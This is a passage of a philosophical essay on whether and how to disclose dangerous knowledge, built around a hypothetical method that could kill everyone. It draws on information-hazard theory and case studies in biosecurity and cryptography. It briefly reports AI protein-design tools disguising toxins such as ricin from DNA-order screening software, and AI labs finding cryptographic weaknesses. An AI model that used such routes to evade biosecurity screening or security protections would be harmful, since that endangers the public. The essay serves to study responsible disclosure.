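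Scanlon later rejected autonomy as the foundation of his theory. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) asks, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He complains that people use the word for several different things, including the capacity to make good decisions, freedom from interference, and responsibility for one's own beliefs. He also thinks his early principle was too broad. For example, it would rule out the usual justification for laws against false advertising, which is that they protect consumers from false beliefs.

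He now begins with the interests people have as speakers, audiences and third parties. To judge a restriction, we have to ask how important these interests are and whether giving the government the power to impose it would threaten them. Under this approach, a government still may not ban political speech on the grounds that it might mislead voters, because people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and governments with that power would be likely to abuse it.

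The revised theory is less tidy, but it takes better account of what people would lose by not being told the life-ending method. Many of them would find it fascinating, and under the theory this is a reason to tell them. But Scanlon also holds that the importance of having true beliefs varies with the subject, and it is hard to think of an aim that most people could pursue better by knowing this method. If anyone used it, they would also be among its victims, along with everyone who had never heard of it. So they now keep their claim to be told, but the danger easily outweighs it.

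### What thinkers and speakers need

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends free speech on the grounds that it is "essential to the development, functioning, and operation of thinkers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People often have to put a thought into words before they can judge it, and they work out many of their views by talking to others. Scanlon's *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) quotes her list of the interests that speech serves. These include people's interests in understanding the truth about themselves and their surroundings, using their imagination, becoming distinctive individuals, learning what they need to know to act morally, and being recognised by others for who they are.

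This is probably the best argument so far for letting the finder tell someone. The discovery may be the most important thing that has ever happened to them. If they tell nobody, they must make the hardest moral decision of their life without advice, their friends will not understand what is troubling them, and nobody will credit them for the work. The danger of the method removes none of these losses, and it makes the lack of advice worse.

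But the finder can meet most of these needs without passing on the method. They could tell a trusted friend that they have found something that could kill everyone and don't know what to do. This is information-that, which has its own risks but is far safer to share than the method. They can write their thoughts in a notebook if they make sure nobody else reads it, or explore the subject in a novel about the end of the world that contains no working instructions. To be safe, they must give up the pleasure of showing someone exactly how the method works and public credit for discovering it, which are real losses but small compared with the danger.

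Scanlon doubts that Shiffrin's appeal to a general interest in expressing the contents of one's mind helps much in deciding which speech to protect. People also express the contents of their minds when they insult their neighbours or give orders to accomplices in a crime. He thinks people have many different reasons for wanting to speak, some much weightier than others, and that it is "unhelpfully monistic and high-minded" to explain them all by self-development, since someone may simply want to influence a particular policy.

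He thinks freedom of thought is different, because people have a strong, general objection to governments interfering with how their minds work. This fits Müller's argument well, since Müller objects to spreading the life-ending method, not to having it. The finder is free to think about it. Shiffrin could reply that thinking and talking are too closely connected to separate in this way. That is often true, but someone who has to think aloud about a terrible discovery needs at most one discreet listener and doesn't have to post it on a website.

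### Whether the public has a legitimate interest

In 2012 a visitor to the website AskPhilosophers asked whether governments should censor material that explains how to commit violent crimes, such as guides to making explosives or poisoning a water supply. Pogge (2012) replied that American law might protect such instructions as speech, but that the moral case for allowing a ban "seems overwhelmingly strong". Pogge argued that making them widely available serves no legitimate public interest and is a considerable danger to the public.

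This claim is hard to deny for the life-ending method. Pogge does not mention the finder's private interest in talking about the discovery, but that interest does not require wide availability either. The claim is less convincing for ordinary explosives. Novelists, quarry workers and citizens debating weapons policy all have legitimate reasons to know something about them, so a ban could deprive the public of useful knowledge, and its supporters would have to show that the danger was greater than that loss.

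As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls speech "uncovered" if it does not engage the values behind free speech. He calls it "covered but unprotected" if it engages those values but causes so much harm that the state may restrict it. The life-ending method would be uncovered on Scanlon's 1972 theory, because it gives hearers a means of acting, not reasons to act. On Shiffrin's theory it would be covered, because explaining it is one way of sharing one's mind, but the danger would leave it unprotected.

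Both theories allow us to keep the method secret. The choice between them matters more when the harm is minor, as with the quiz-cheating trick, because describing the trick to a friend is also a way of sharing one's mind. If Shiffrin is right, Müller should say that there is no *sufficient* further reason to spread the life-ending method, rather than that there is none.

Pogge also warns that any ban must be narrow and precise, because governments can easily use a broad or vague one to prosecute or intimidate their legitimate opponents. Governments have often done this in wartime, using laws against dangerous sedition to suppress legitimate protest.

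The railway sabotage case shows how a restriction can widen even without a vague statute. According to Müller, the German railway company objected to two articles in the magazine *Radikal*, and search engines removed links to them at its request. The company also asked the website Indymedia to remove its links to mirror sites of *Radikal*, and won in court when Indymedia refused. Those sites were copies of a political magazine, so they presumably contained a good deal of political writing as well as the sabotage instructions.

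Fear of this kind of abuse is a strong reason to limit what governments may ban, but not a reason to publish the life-ending method, because someone who finds it and keeps quiet gives governments no new power.

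## Reasons for spreading that come from defence, warning and checking

A finder who keeps quiet also gives nobody a chance to prepare. If somebody less scrupulous discovers the same method next year, there will be no antidote and nobody watching for the first signs of trouble. So even people who care only about preventing the method's use may have reasons to pass it on. Müller will find these reasons harder to set aside than the pleasure of knowing things, because he also wants to prevent the method's use.

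### Müller's specialists

Müller himself gives one of the best of these reasons when he calls for experts on poisons and bombs. He wants "a few specialists that know as much about these techniques as possible". He accepts that in computing such experts would also be the most dangerous hackers, and he says that society must control what they do.

Teaching a technique to a specialist spreads it to one more person, but the specialist can then treat the victims or defuse the bomb. This is the kind of further reason Müller said he could not see. A toxicologist would be just as useful even if poisoning someone had never been justified.

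So if anything at all could be done about the life-ending method, the fourth step of Müller's argument is false as he states it. He can repair it by saying there is no further reason to spread the method beyond the few people who could help guard against it. Under the repaired argument, posting the method online is still wrong, but the finder may tell a suitable expert, though it may be hard to choose one.

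### Picking locks in public

People who favour wider disclosure often appeal to the history of locks. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two famous English locks, one by Chubb and one by Bramah. Bramah's firm had long offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open its lock, and Hobbs opened it after about fifty hours of work. Some people thought it wrong to discuss such weaknesses openly, because burglars might learn about them.

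Charles Tomlinson replied to them in an 1853 treatise on locks that drew on Hobbs's work. He argued that burglars already knew more about their trade than any book could teach them, while honest people needed to know which locks to trust. He compared the complaint with earlier fears that exposing how London milk was adulterated would teach people to adulterate it, when the milkmen already knew how and only their customers learned anything.

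Auguste Kerckhoffs took a similar view of cryptography in 1883, writing that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured a full description of it, as long as the key stayed secret. A century later, software companies and government agencies were keeping flaws in computer systems secret, while criminals shared the flaws they had found with each other. The people who ran the systems often didn't know about either set of flaws. Frustrated hackers set up mailing lists to publish them. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), security specialists now widely consider relying on obscurity inadequate, though they may never agree on what kind of openness suits each system.

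Tomlinson's argument depends on attackers already having the information and on defenders being able to act on it. Neither is true of the life-ending method if only the finder knows it and nobody can defend against it. Whether attackers already have the information also depends on who they are. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) discuss the risks of spreading true information, which Bostrom calls information hazards. They think it can be safe to share an easy discovery widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers have probably made it already. If the attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, since many of them would never have made it on their own. Tomlinson was writing about professional burglars, but people who want to kill everyone are more likely to be amateurs.

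### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

The legal scholar Peter Swire set out to explain why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders to fix the weakness or to learn that it exists. The answers give four types of case:

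| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

A convoy's route belongs in the military box, because an enemy could use it to sink the ships, while the crews who need it already have it. The design of a good cipher belongs in the open source box. If banks discover a new kind of fraud, spreading the details could greatly help both defenders and criminals, so it makes sense for the banks to tell one another but not the newspapers.

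Swire thinks computer security differs from military security mainly because attackers can try again. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with little effort, so they are likely to find a weakness even if it is kept secret. Defenders also learn from the attacks. Nobody would learn anything from a successful use of the life-ending method, so the experience that led programmers to favour openness is a poor guide to it.

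Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can reach them privately or order them to act. The life-ending method threatens eight billion people, but nearly all of them are only potential victims, not defenders in Swire's sense, because they could not use knowledge of the method to protect anyone.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe extended the question from security flaws to scientific research, mainly in artificial intelligence, where researchers had borrowed the habits of computer security. They thought the answer depended on factors such as whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could apply it, whether publication would lead more people to look for a solution, and how easily a solution could reach everyone who needed it. They argued that disclosing software flaws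 often favours defence, but that this shouldn't be assumed of AI research.

How much spreading the information helps defenders depends a good deal on how easily a solution can be distributed. A software company can send a correction to millions of machines overnight, but fixing a weak type of door lock requires somebody to visit every door. Vaccines can take years to develop and distribute, and if a method of attack exploits a feature all living cells share, there may be nothing to replace that feature with.

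### A weakness that people can repair

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to disclose about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the attacks carried little danger.

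The December findings were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that its own researchers and OpenAI's had each discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Both companies had told the US government about these flaws and restricted access to the findings, and neither was publishing its methods. They also said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

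This decision separates two things that Tomlinson treated together: the warning about a weakness and the method of attacking it. Everyone who runs a website needs to know that the old cryptography is weak and what to replace it with, but hardly any of them need to know how to attack it. Replacing a whole cipher also reveals little about the attack, whereas hackers can often work out a software flaw by comparing the corrected program with the old one. So even where a repair exists, the need for defence may support telling the public about the problem and the repair, but only a few people how the attack works.

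A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She accepts that people should disclose such discoveries carefully, especially when others need time to assess them and respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People come to trust cryptographic systems that withstand scrutiny, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries.

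American officials were more worried. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused it, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

Goldwasser's case against a pause is good as long as a repair exists, because finding a weakness sooner leaves more time to fix it. The case is weaker for messages already copied and stored, since no new cipher can protect them. It doesn't support research on the life-ending method if there is no repair, because earlier discovery would then only give thieves more time to steal the method.

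A repair also helps only if people use it. In O'Reilly's *Open Source and Security*, a programmer who had agonised over when to announce a software flaw complains that after he did, "half the world didn't do a damn thing". A worm was soon spreading across the internet. There was still reason to announce it, since the other half could protect themselves. But anyone who publishes a method because a defence is available should take into account the people who will not adopt that defence.

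### When there may be no defence

Apart from an antidote, defences against the life-ending method could include government restrictions on an ingredient or monitoring of people who buy it. Governments need not tell many people how the method works, since a customs officer can look for a substance without knowing why it is on the list. But sometimes the people defending against a threat need specific knowledge. Supporters of the H5N1 bird flu studies argued that people tracking the virus in the wild had to know which mutations to look for.

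Lists of this kind can reveal dangerous information. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. This suggests giving guards the pieces that are easy to discover, where possible.

If none of these measures could work, the need for defence gives no reason at all to spread the method, because nobody would be safer for knowing it. But the finder can't be sure of this at the start. If one person can't think of a defence over a weekend, that is weak evidence that there is none, so there may still be a case for telling a few people who are better placed to look for one.

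The strength of that case depends on how likely it is that somebody else will find the method. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone rediscovers it and uses it, and that 20 experts would have a one-in-ten chance of finding a complete defence. Telling them would, on average, reduce the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points, though they would need some time to find the defence. If each expert has a one-in-a-million chance of using the method in a given year, telling them also adds 0.002 points of risk, which is a fiftieth of the reduction. If the annual chance of rediscovery and use were only one in ten million, the added risk would be far greater than the reduction, and the finder should tell nobody.

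Telling a million people instead of 20 would be a mistake in both cases. At the same p, a million holders would create a 63% annual risk, and no defence could make up for that unless it arrived almost at once. The need for defence therefore justifies only limited spread of a method like Müller's, and none once it is clear that nothing can be done.

### Warning people who might cause harm by accident

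Some people need to know about a danger so that they don't cause it themselves. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in the same way.

Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that the information was purely a danger to society. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result had been predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that a smallpox vaccine might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs.

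The government's reason supports telling virologists that a certain kind of change is dangerous. It's less clear that it supports publishing how to make the change, since people can avoid a danger without knowing how to create it. But virologists may not be able to tell from a vague warning which experiments to avoid, and there are too many of them to reach in secret. So the need to warn can justify spreading some details fairly widely, but only the ones people need to recognise the mistake.

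Warnings can also attract people who want to cause harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, the public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol led Japan to think that Western powers considered such weapons useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Neither warning contained instructions. If the finder of the life-ending method announces that it exists, some people will start looking for it.

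Thirty-eight scientists took that kind of risk in December 2024, when they warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. But they feared that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences and predators that limit ordinary bacteria, and could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants over much of the world.

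Along with the article, the group published a long technical report on how someone might eventually make mirror bacteria and what harm they could do. The group gave this detail, rather than only a warning, because it wanted a broad discussion while the work was still easy to stop, and because other scientists could hardly judge the danger without seeing the reasoning. It recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support such attempts. One member of the group, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

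Scientists continued the discussion in 2025 at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Much of the disagreement is now about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are not alive, and they could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A ban that began too early in the research would therefore block useful medicines.

Publishing seems to have been the right decision, but the circumstances were favourable. The people most likely to make mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists who would want to know about the danger, and no reader could use the report to make them. The life-ending method, by contrast, already works, and no innocent researchers are heading towards it by a known route. If some were, the finder would have a strong reason to warn them, and might have to tell them a good deal, but would have no similar reason to tell the public.

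### Checking whether the danger is real

A method that looks as if it would kill everyone may do nothing, and if the finder keeps it secret, no one else can point out the mistake. Society might then restrict a whole branch of science to guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited the number of groups able to develop one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so an effective treatment may have existed all along.

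The cryptography dispute gives a quicker comparison between published and withheld findings. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Only a small group could judge the withheld findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin fell sharply, and a US official felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food.

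These cases show that dangerous claims need checking, but not that everyone has to check them. Suppose there is an even chance that the finder is wrong, and that each checker, working independently, would catch the mistake 70% of the time. The chance of an uncaught mistake falls from 50% to 15% with one checker, 4.5% with two and about 0.1% with five. Each extra checker reduces that chance by much less than the one before, but adds nearly the same risk of misuse. At some point, probably quite early, adding another checker is no longer worth the risk.

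Real checkers are not fully independent, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, as happened when scientists underestimated the American nuclear test of 1954. Adding one chemist to a group of physicists may therefore be better than adding five more physicists. The best argument for public checking is that nobody knows in advance who will notice the error, and it could be a stranger. But publishing the life-ending method to find out whether it works is a terrible test, because if it does work, somebody may use it.

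Some discoveries can be checked without being shared. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) observes that a full attack on a signature scheme is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures. The finder could even keep the code secret and forge signatures on messages that the checkers choose. In the 1980s, Goldwasser helped develop a general version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. More subtle attacks are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states what it should.

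The finder of the life-ending method can't demonstrate that it works. Some of the steps might be testable separately and harmlessly, but someone would have to check the rest by reading it and thinking it through. The need for checking is therefore a good reason to tell a handful of people with different expertise before asking anyone to make large sacrifices for secrecy.

### Giving the method to everyone

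A bolder proposal is to let everyone have the method, so that nobody dares to use it. People have argued this way about nuclear weapons. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, later said he had worried about the dangers of an American monopoly. In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because states become cautious when their enemies can retaliate. Morton Kaplan had imagined the extreme case in 1957, a "unit veto" system in which every state could destroy any attacker but could not save itself.

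Whether or not the deterrence argument works for states with bombs, it fails for the life-ending method. The threat of retaliation deters people by adding to the harm they would suffer if they attacked. Anyone who uses the life-ending method dies with everyone else, so nobody is left to retaliate. Someone willing to do that would not be deterred by knowing that their neighbours also know the method.

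Some people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" might want everyone dead, and such people are even harder to deter because they want the threatened punishment. Müller thinks that if people could download and copy nuclear weapons like software, some terrorist group would already have used one.

Deterrence also has no realistic chance of working if everyone knows the method. With eight billion holders acting independently, keeping the risk of use below 1% a year would require p, each holder's yearly chance of using the method, to average about one in 800 billion. If p would otherwise be one in a million, deterrence would have to stop all but one in 800,000 of the people who would have used the method.

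If everyone knew how to end the world, that knowledge might deter lesser wrongs. A small country could threaten to end the world if anyone invaded it, and an aggressor might believe the threat. But a kidnapper surrounded by police, or anyone facing prison or eviction, could make the same threat. Governments would have to give in to each threat or risk everyone's life by treating it as a bluff.

The case for giving the method to one rival government is slightly better. A government that had it alone could blackmail the rest of the world, and a rival with the same method might discourage this by making a threat of its own. But the world would then depend on the restraint of two governments that had each threatened to destroy it.

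## How much to withhold, from whom, and who decides

Defence and checking are reasons to tell a few experts about the life-ending method, but not to publish it. A finder who accepts these reasons still has to decide how much to tell the experts, what to tell everyone else, and whether to make these decisions alone.

### Details, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can create a risk. A data hazard is a specific set of details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. The idea of making a bomb by splitting atoms, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public. People who want to do harm have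 many options, and pointing out the most promising ones saves them a long search.

What the finder should withhold depends on what the dangerous readers lack. If the principle behind the life-ending method is common knowledge and only the quantities are hard to work out, the finder can discuss the principle and withhold the quantities. If anyone who had the idea could fill in the details, leaving them out achieves almost nothing. If every part of the method is in textbooks and the finder merely noticed that two parts fit together, even a reading list could reveal the connection.

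Attention hazards also weaken the common excuse that the information is already public. A recipe that has sat unread in an old journal becomes more dangerous when a newspaper names the journal. The excuse is more convincing when the idea is famous, since one more article about the existence of nuclear weapons will not alert anybody.

### Secrecy that attracts attention

Hiding something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom writes that "secrets have a special allure," and an enemy who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

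Lewis and colleagues think secrecy is especially likely to backfire when it comes late. A public row over whether scientists should have released information draws attention to that information, shows people with bad intentions which approaches the experts fear, and rewards researchers who want notoriety. The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu studies roughly followed this pattern. Ron Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta when an American advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers. By the time the board changed its mind and the papers came out, far more people had heard of them.

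It is therefore better to decide what to withhold before the work begins, or at least before anyone outside the laboratory hears about it. But secrecy is hardest to hold to account when outsiders don't know about it, because they can't object to a decision they haven't heard of.

### More than one scale

Lewis and colleagues argue that the right amount of openness depends on who might use the information as well as on what it is. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat the choice as a single scale from openness to secrecy, as people often do. A finding that is dangerous if a hostile state learns it can be harmless if a terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the equipment to use it.

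Openness can also protect people from one threat while exposing them to another. In the bird flu studies, the mutations that might have helped an attacker were the same ones that people tracking the virus wanted to look for, so no level of openness is safest against both a deliberate pandemic and a natural one.

Lewis and colleagues suggest disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages people likely to misuse it relative to those likely to use it well. Scientists might check who is asking for the data, avoid mentioning a misuse that readers could infer, or leave practical know-how out of the published paper. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and Lewis and colleagues admit that the measures may stop working as science becomes more accessible.

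The line is less misleading for the life-ending method than for bird flu, because publishing the method in full is clearly the worst option. Even so, telling twenty toxicologists is very different from telling twenty strangers.

### A toxin without its sequence

Scientists can choose the right information to withhold but withhold it from the wrong people, as happened with the botulinum toxin that seemed to resist treatment. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin while investigating a case of infant botulism, and it looked like the first new type in more than 40 years. According to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, the researchers consulted several federal agencies before deciding to leave the genetic sequence out of their published work, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database.

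Fouchier thought they could have waited until an antitoxin existed. "Why rush now?" he asked in an article by Branswell for *Scientific American*. The deputy editor of the journal that published the finding replied that it was important enough to tell other scientists about. The journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

Other laboratories could not test the claim without the sequence or the bacteria. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the strain. They found that its toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile protected mice against it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californian team had tested an older and weaker antitoxin. The original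 alarm still had some basis, since *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* notes that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the reference types.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the federal biosecurity board, praised the researchers for warning of the danger without publishing the sequence. But he thought they should have shared the strain sooner and sent the sequence confidentially to qualified laboratories. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release, to prevent scientists from using secrecy against their competitors. The department answered that there was no immediate threat, so it had chosen to proceed carefully.

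Keim seems to be right. Keeping the sequence from the public did little harm, but keeping it from the people who could test the claim delayed the discovery that a working antitoxin already existed. The journal also chose a bad condition for releasing the sequence, because withholding it made that discovery harder.

### Access in tiers

A more recent case comes close to what Keim wanted. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, from the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team spent ten months working confidentially with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to study the weakness and improve the software. The team published only after the improvements were widely in use. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the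 work, says the updated software can flag proteins of concern even after someone has redesigned them.

The team also had to decide what to do with its data and code, which could help someone look for remaining gaps. Some of the government agencies and experts it consulted wanted full openness so that others could repeat the work, while some wanted restraint. The team sorted the material into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Scientists who want the restricted material apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, giving their name, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material.

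The arrangement also includes provisions for the long term, because the people who first agree to keep a secret usually lose enthusiasm while it still needs keeping. The nonprofit can release material once the risk subsides, another organisation can take over if the nonprofit closes, and an endowment pays for the work.

Others want to use graded access more widely. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers at the RAND Corporation score a project's findings for the probability and the impact of misuse, each on a five-point scale. The scores place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, and an independent body checks the judgement. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting only a narrow set of data about pathogens, leaving nearly everything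 else open, and having governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

Checking applicants takes time, and a delay that hardly matters for a rare toxin could lead to many deaths in an epidemic. A blogger at the University of Virginia raised this worry in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Checks can also be unfair, since a scientist at a famous university will look legitimate more easily than an equally good one at an obscure institute. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* therefore recommends that those who control access balance security against fairness.

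Tiered access works when many people have a good use for the information and few of them are dangerous. It suits the life-ending method poorly, because hardly anyone could have a good reason to see it and a single bad decision by the committee could end all life.

### Choosing the trusted few

An employer's name and a stated purpose may show that an applicant is a real scientist, but not that the applicant can be trusted with everyone's life. Müller noticed that the computer experts who are best at defense can also be the most dangerous attackers. Similarly, a brilliant chemist with a drinking problem and a grudge might be a worse choice than a merely competent chemist without either.

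Learning the method can also make someone a target, a risk Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard." Anyone who knew how to kill everyone would be worth kidnapping, so before telling anyone the method, the finder should ask whether they are willing to hear something very dangerous.

People who are told a secret tend to have trusted friends of their own. If the finder tells three people, each of them tells three more, and this goes on for five rounds, 363 people will know, and the finder will have chosen only three of them. This can happen even if everyone is careful to tell only people they trust.

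### Who decides, and whether it would work

These difficulties suggest that someone other than the finder should decide what to withhold. Douglas and Savulescu call for an "ethics of knowledge", which would include principles about what scientists should try to find out and pass on. They list three ways of applying it: leaving scientists and their institutions to deal with misuse as they see fit, requiring them to assess the risk but letting them choose how to respond, or requiring an independent body to consider certain projects before anyone funds, carries out or publishes them.

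In *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, Pierce (2012) replies that putting this into practice "could be as alarming as what it seeks to prevent". She asks who should decide, in whose interests, and whether the exercise could achieve its goal.

Her first question is a good one, because Douglas and Savulescu say that ethicists are "uniquely placed" to settle how to weigh security against scientific freedom. Ethicists may be good at clarifying the values, but that doesn't entitle them to choose for everyone else. In Douglas and Savulescu's opening example, a biologist finds a cheap way to make synthetic viruses that could bring new treatments to poor countries but also let terrorists devastate humanity. Patients who would otherwise go untreated might accept more risk than people with good hospitals, and a committee drawn from only one of these groups would probably favour that group.

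For the life-ending method, this question matters less, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive. Whether review would work is a harder question. A committee can assess only what people show it, and a finder determined to publish could bypass it. Its members would also learn the method, and anyone who wanted to steal the world's most dangerous discoveries would have good reason to target a committee that reviewed them. It would be safer for the committee to start with a description of what the method does, and to ask how it works only if the decision depends on that.

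### Scientists and institutions

A scientist might say that preventing misuse is a regulator's job. Douglas considers this the most promising defence of researchers who ignore how others will use their work. It relies on a division of moral labour, in which people take on different responsibilities because this serves everyone better. A lawyer, for example, argues for her own client and leaves it to the legal system to see that verdicts are generally just. Similarly, scientists could pursue the truth while institutions judged the risks. This would avoid duplicating work, give the job to people with the right mix of expertise, and let them assess whole types of research at once.

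Douglas objects that this division of labour works only if both scientists and institutions do their part, and he thinks the institutions often don't. Ethics committees usually ask how scientists will treat the people in their experiments, not how others might misuse the results, and most funders don't consider misuse either. Scientists can therefore hardly justify ignoring misuse by saying that these institutions will deal with it.

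He argues that even with good institutions, scientists should make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe risk. Such cases are rare, so this would be a small burden, and it could prevent some terrible misuses. The life-ending method is such a case. Its finder can't leave the matter to a regulator, because no regulator will know about the method until the finder discloses it.

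### When the most optimistic person decides

Suppose several people have the method and all want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether to publish it. If any of them can publish without the others' consent, whoever most favors publishing effectively decides for the group.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, even if the bidders' estimates are right on average.

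The formula for the danger from many holders also applies to the decision to publish, even if no holder is malicious. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking they should publish, the chance that somebody publishes is 41% with five holders and 88% with twenty.

In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, each person estimates the value of acting with a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high. If acting is worse than not acting by one standard deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging that acting is better. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half.

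Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake. They are more certain that Thomas Austin made one when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and his rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

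### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. They describe three ways to do this.

The people who hold the information could share their evidence and try to agree. But they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree after talking, and sharing the evidence may spread the information in dispute.

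The holders could instead each correct their own judgement, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. A holder who favours publishing would ask how likely that choice is to be right if everyone else with the method has decided against it. In one version of the model, each of two holders should act only if the benefit seems to exceed about half a standard deviation of their error, and each of four only if it exceeds a full standard deviation. This needs no communication, but each holder must guess how many holders there are and reason more carefully than most people can.

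The last approach is to defer to the group in action while continuing to disagree in thought. The holders might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or each imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would help. If publishing would be a mistake and each holder has an independent 10% chance of favouring it, these are the chances that it happens:

| Rule | Five holders | Twenty holders |
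|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 88% |
| One person decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | less than one in a million |

The figures for voting are too optimistic, because the holders' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It is also unclear who should vote. Restricting the vote to people able to publish excludes anyone who found the idea too dangerous to pursue, which biases the result towards publishing. Including everyone the decision affects would mean telling eight billion people about the idea.

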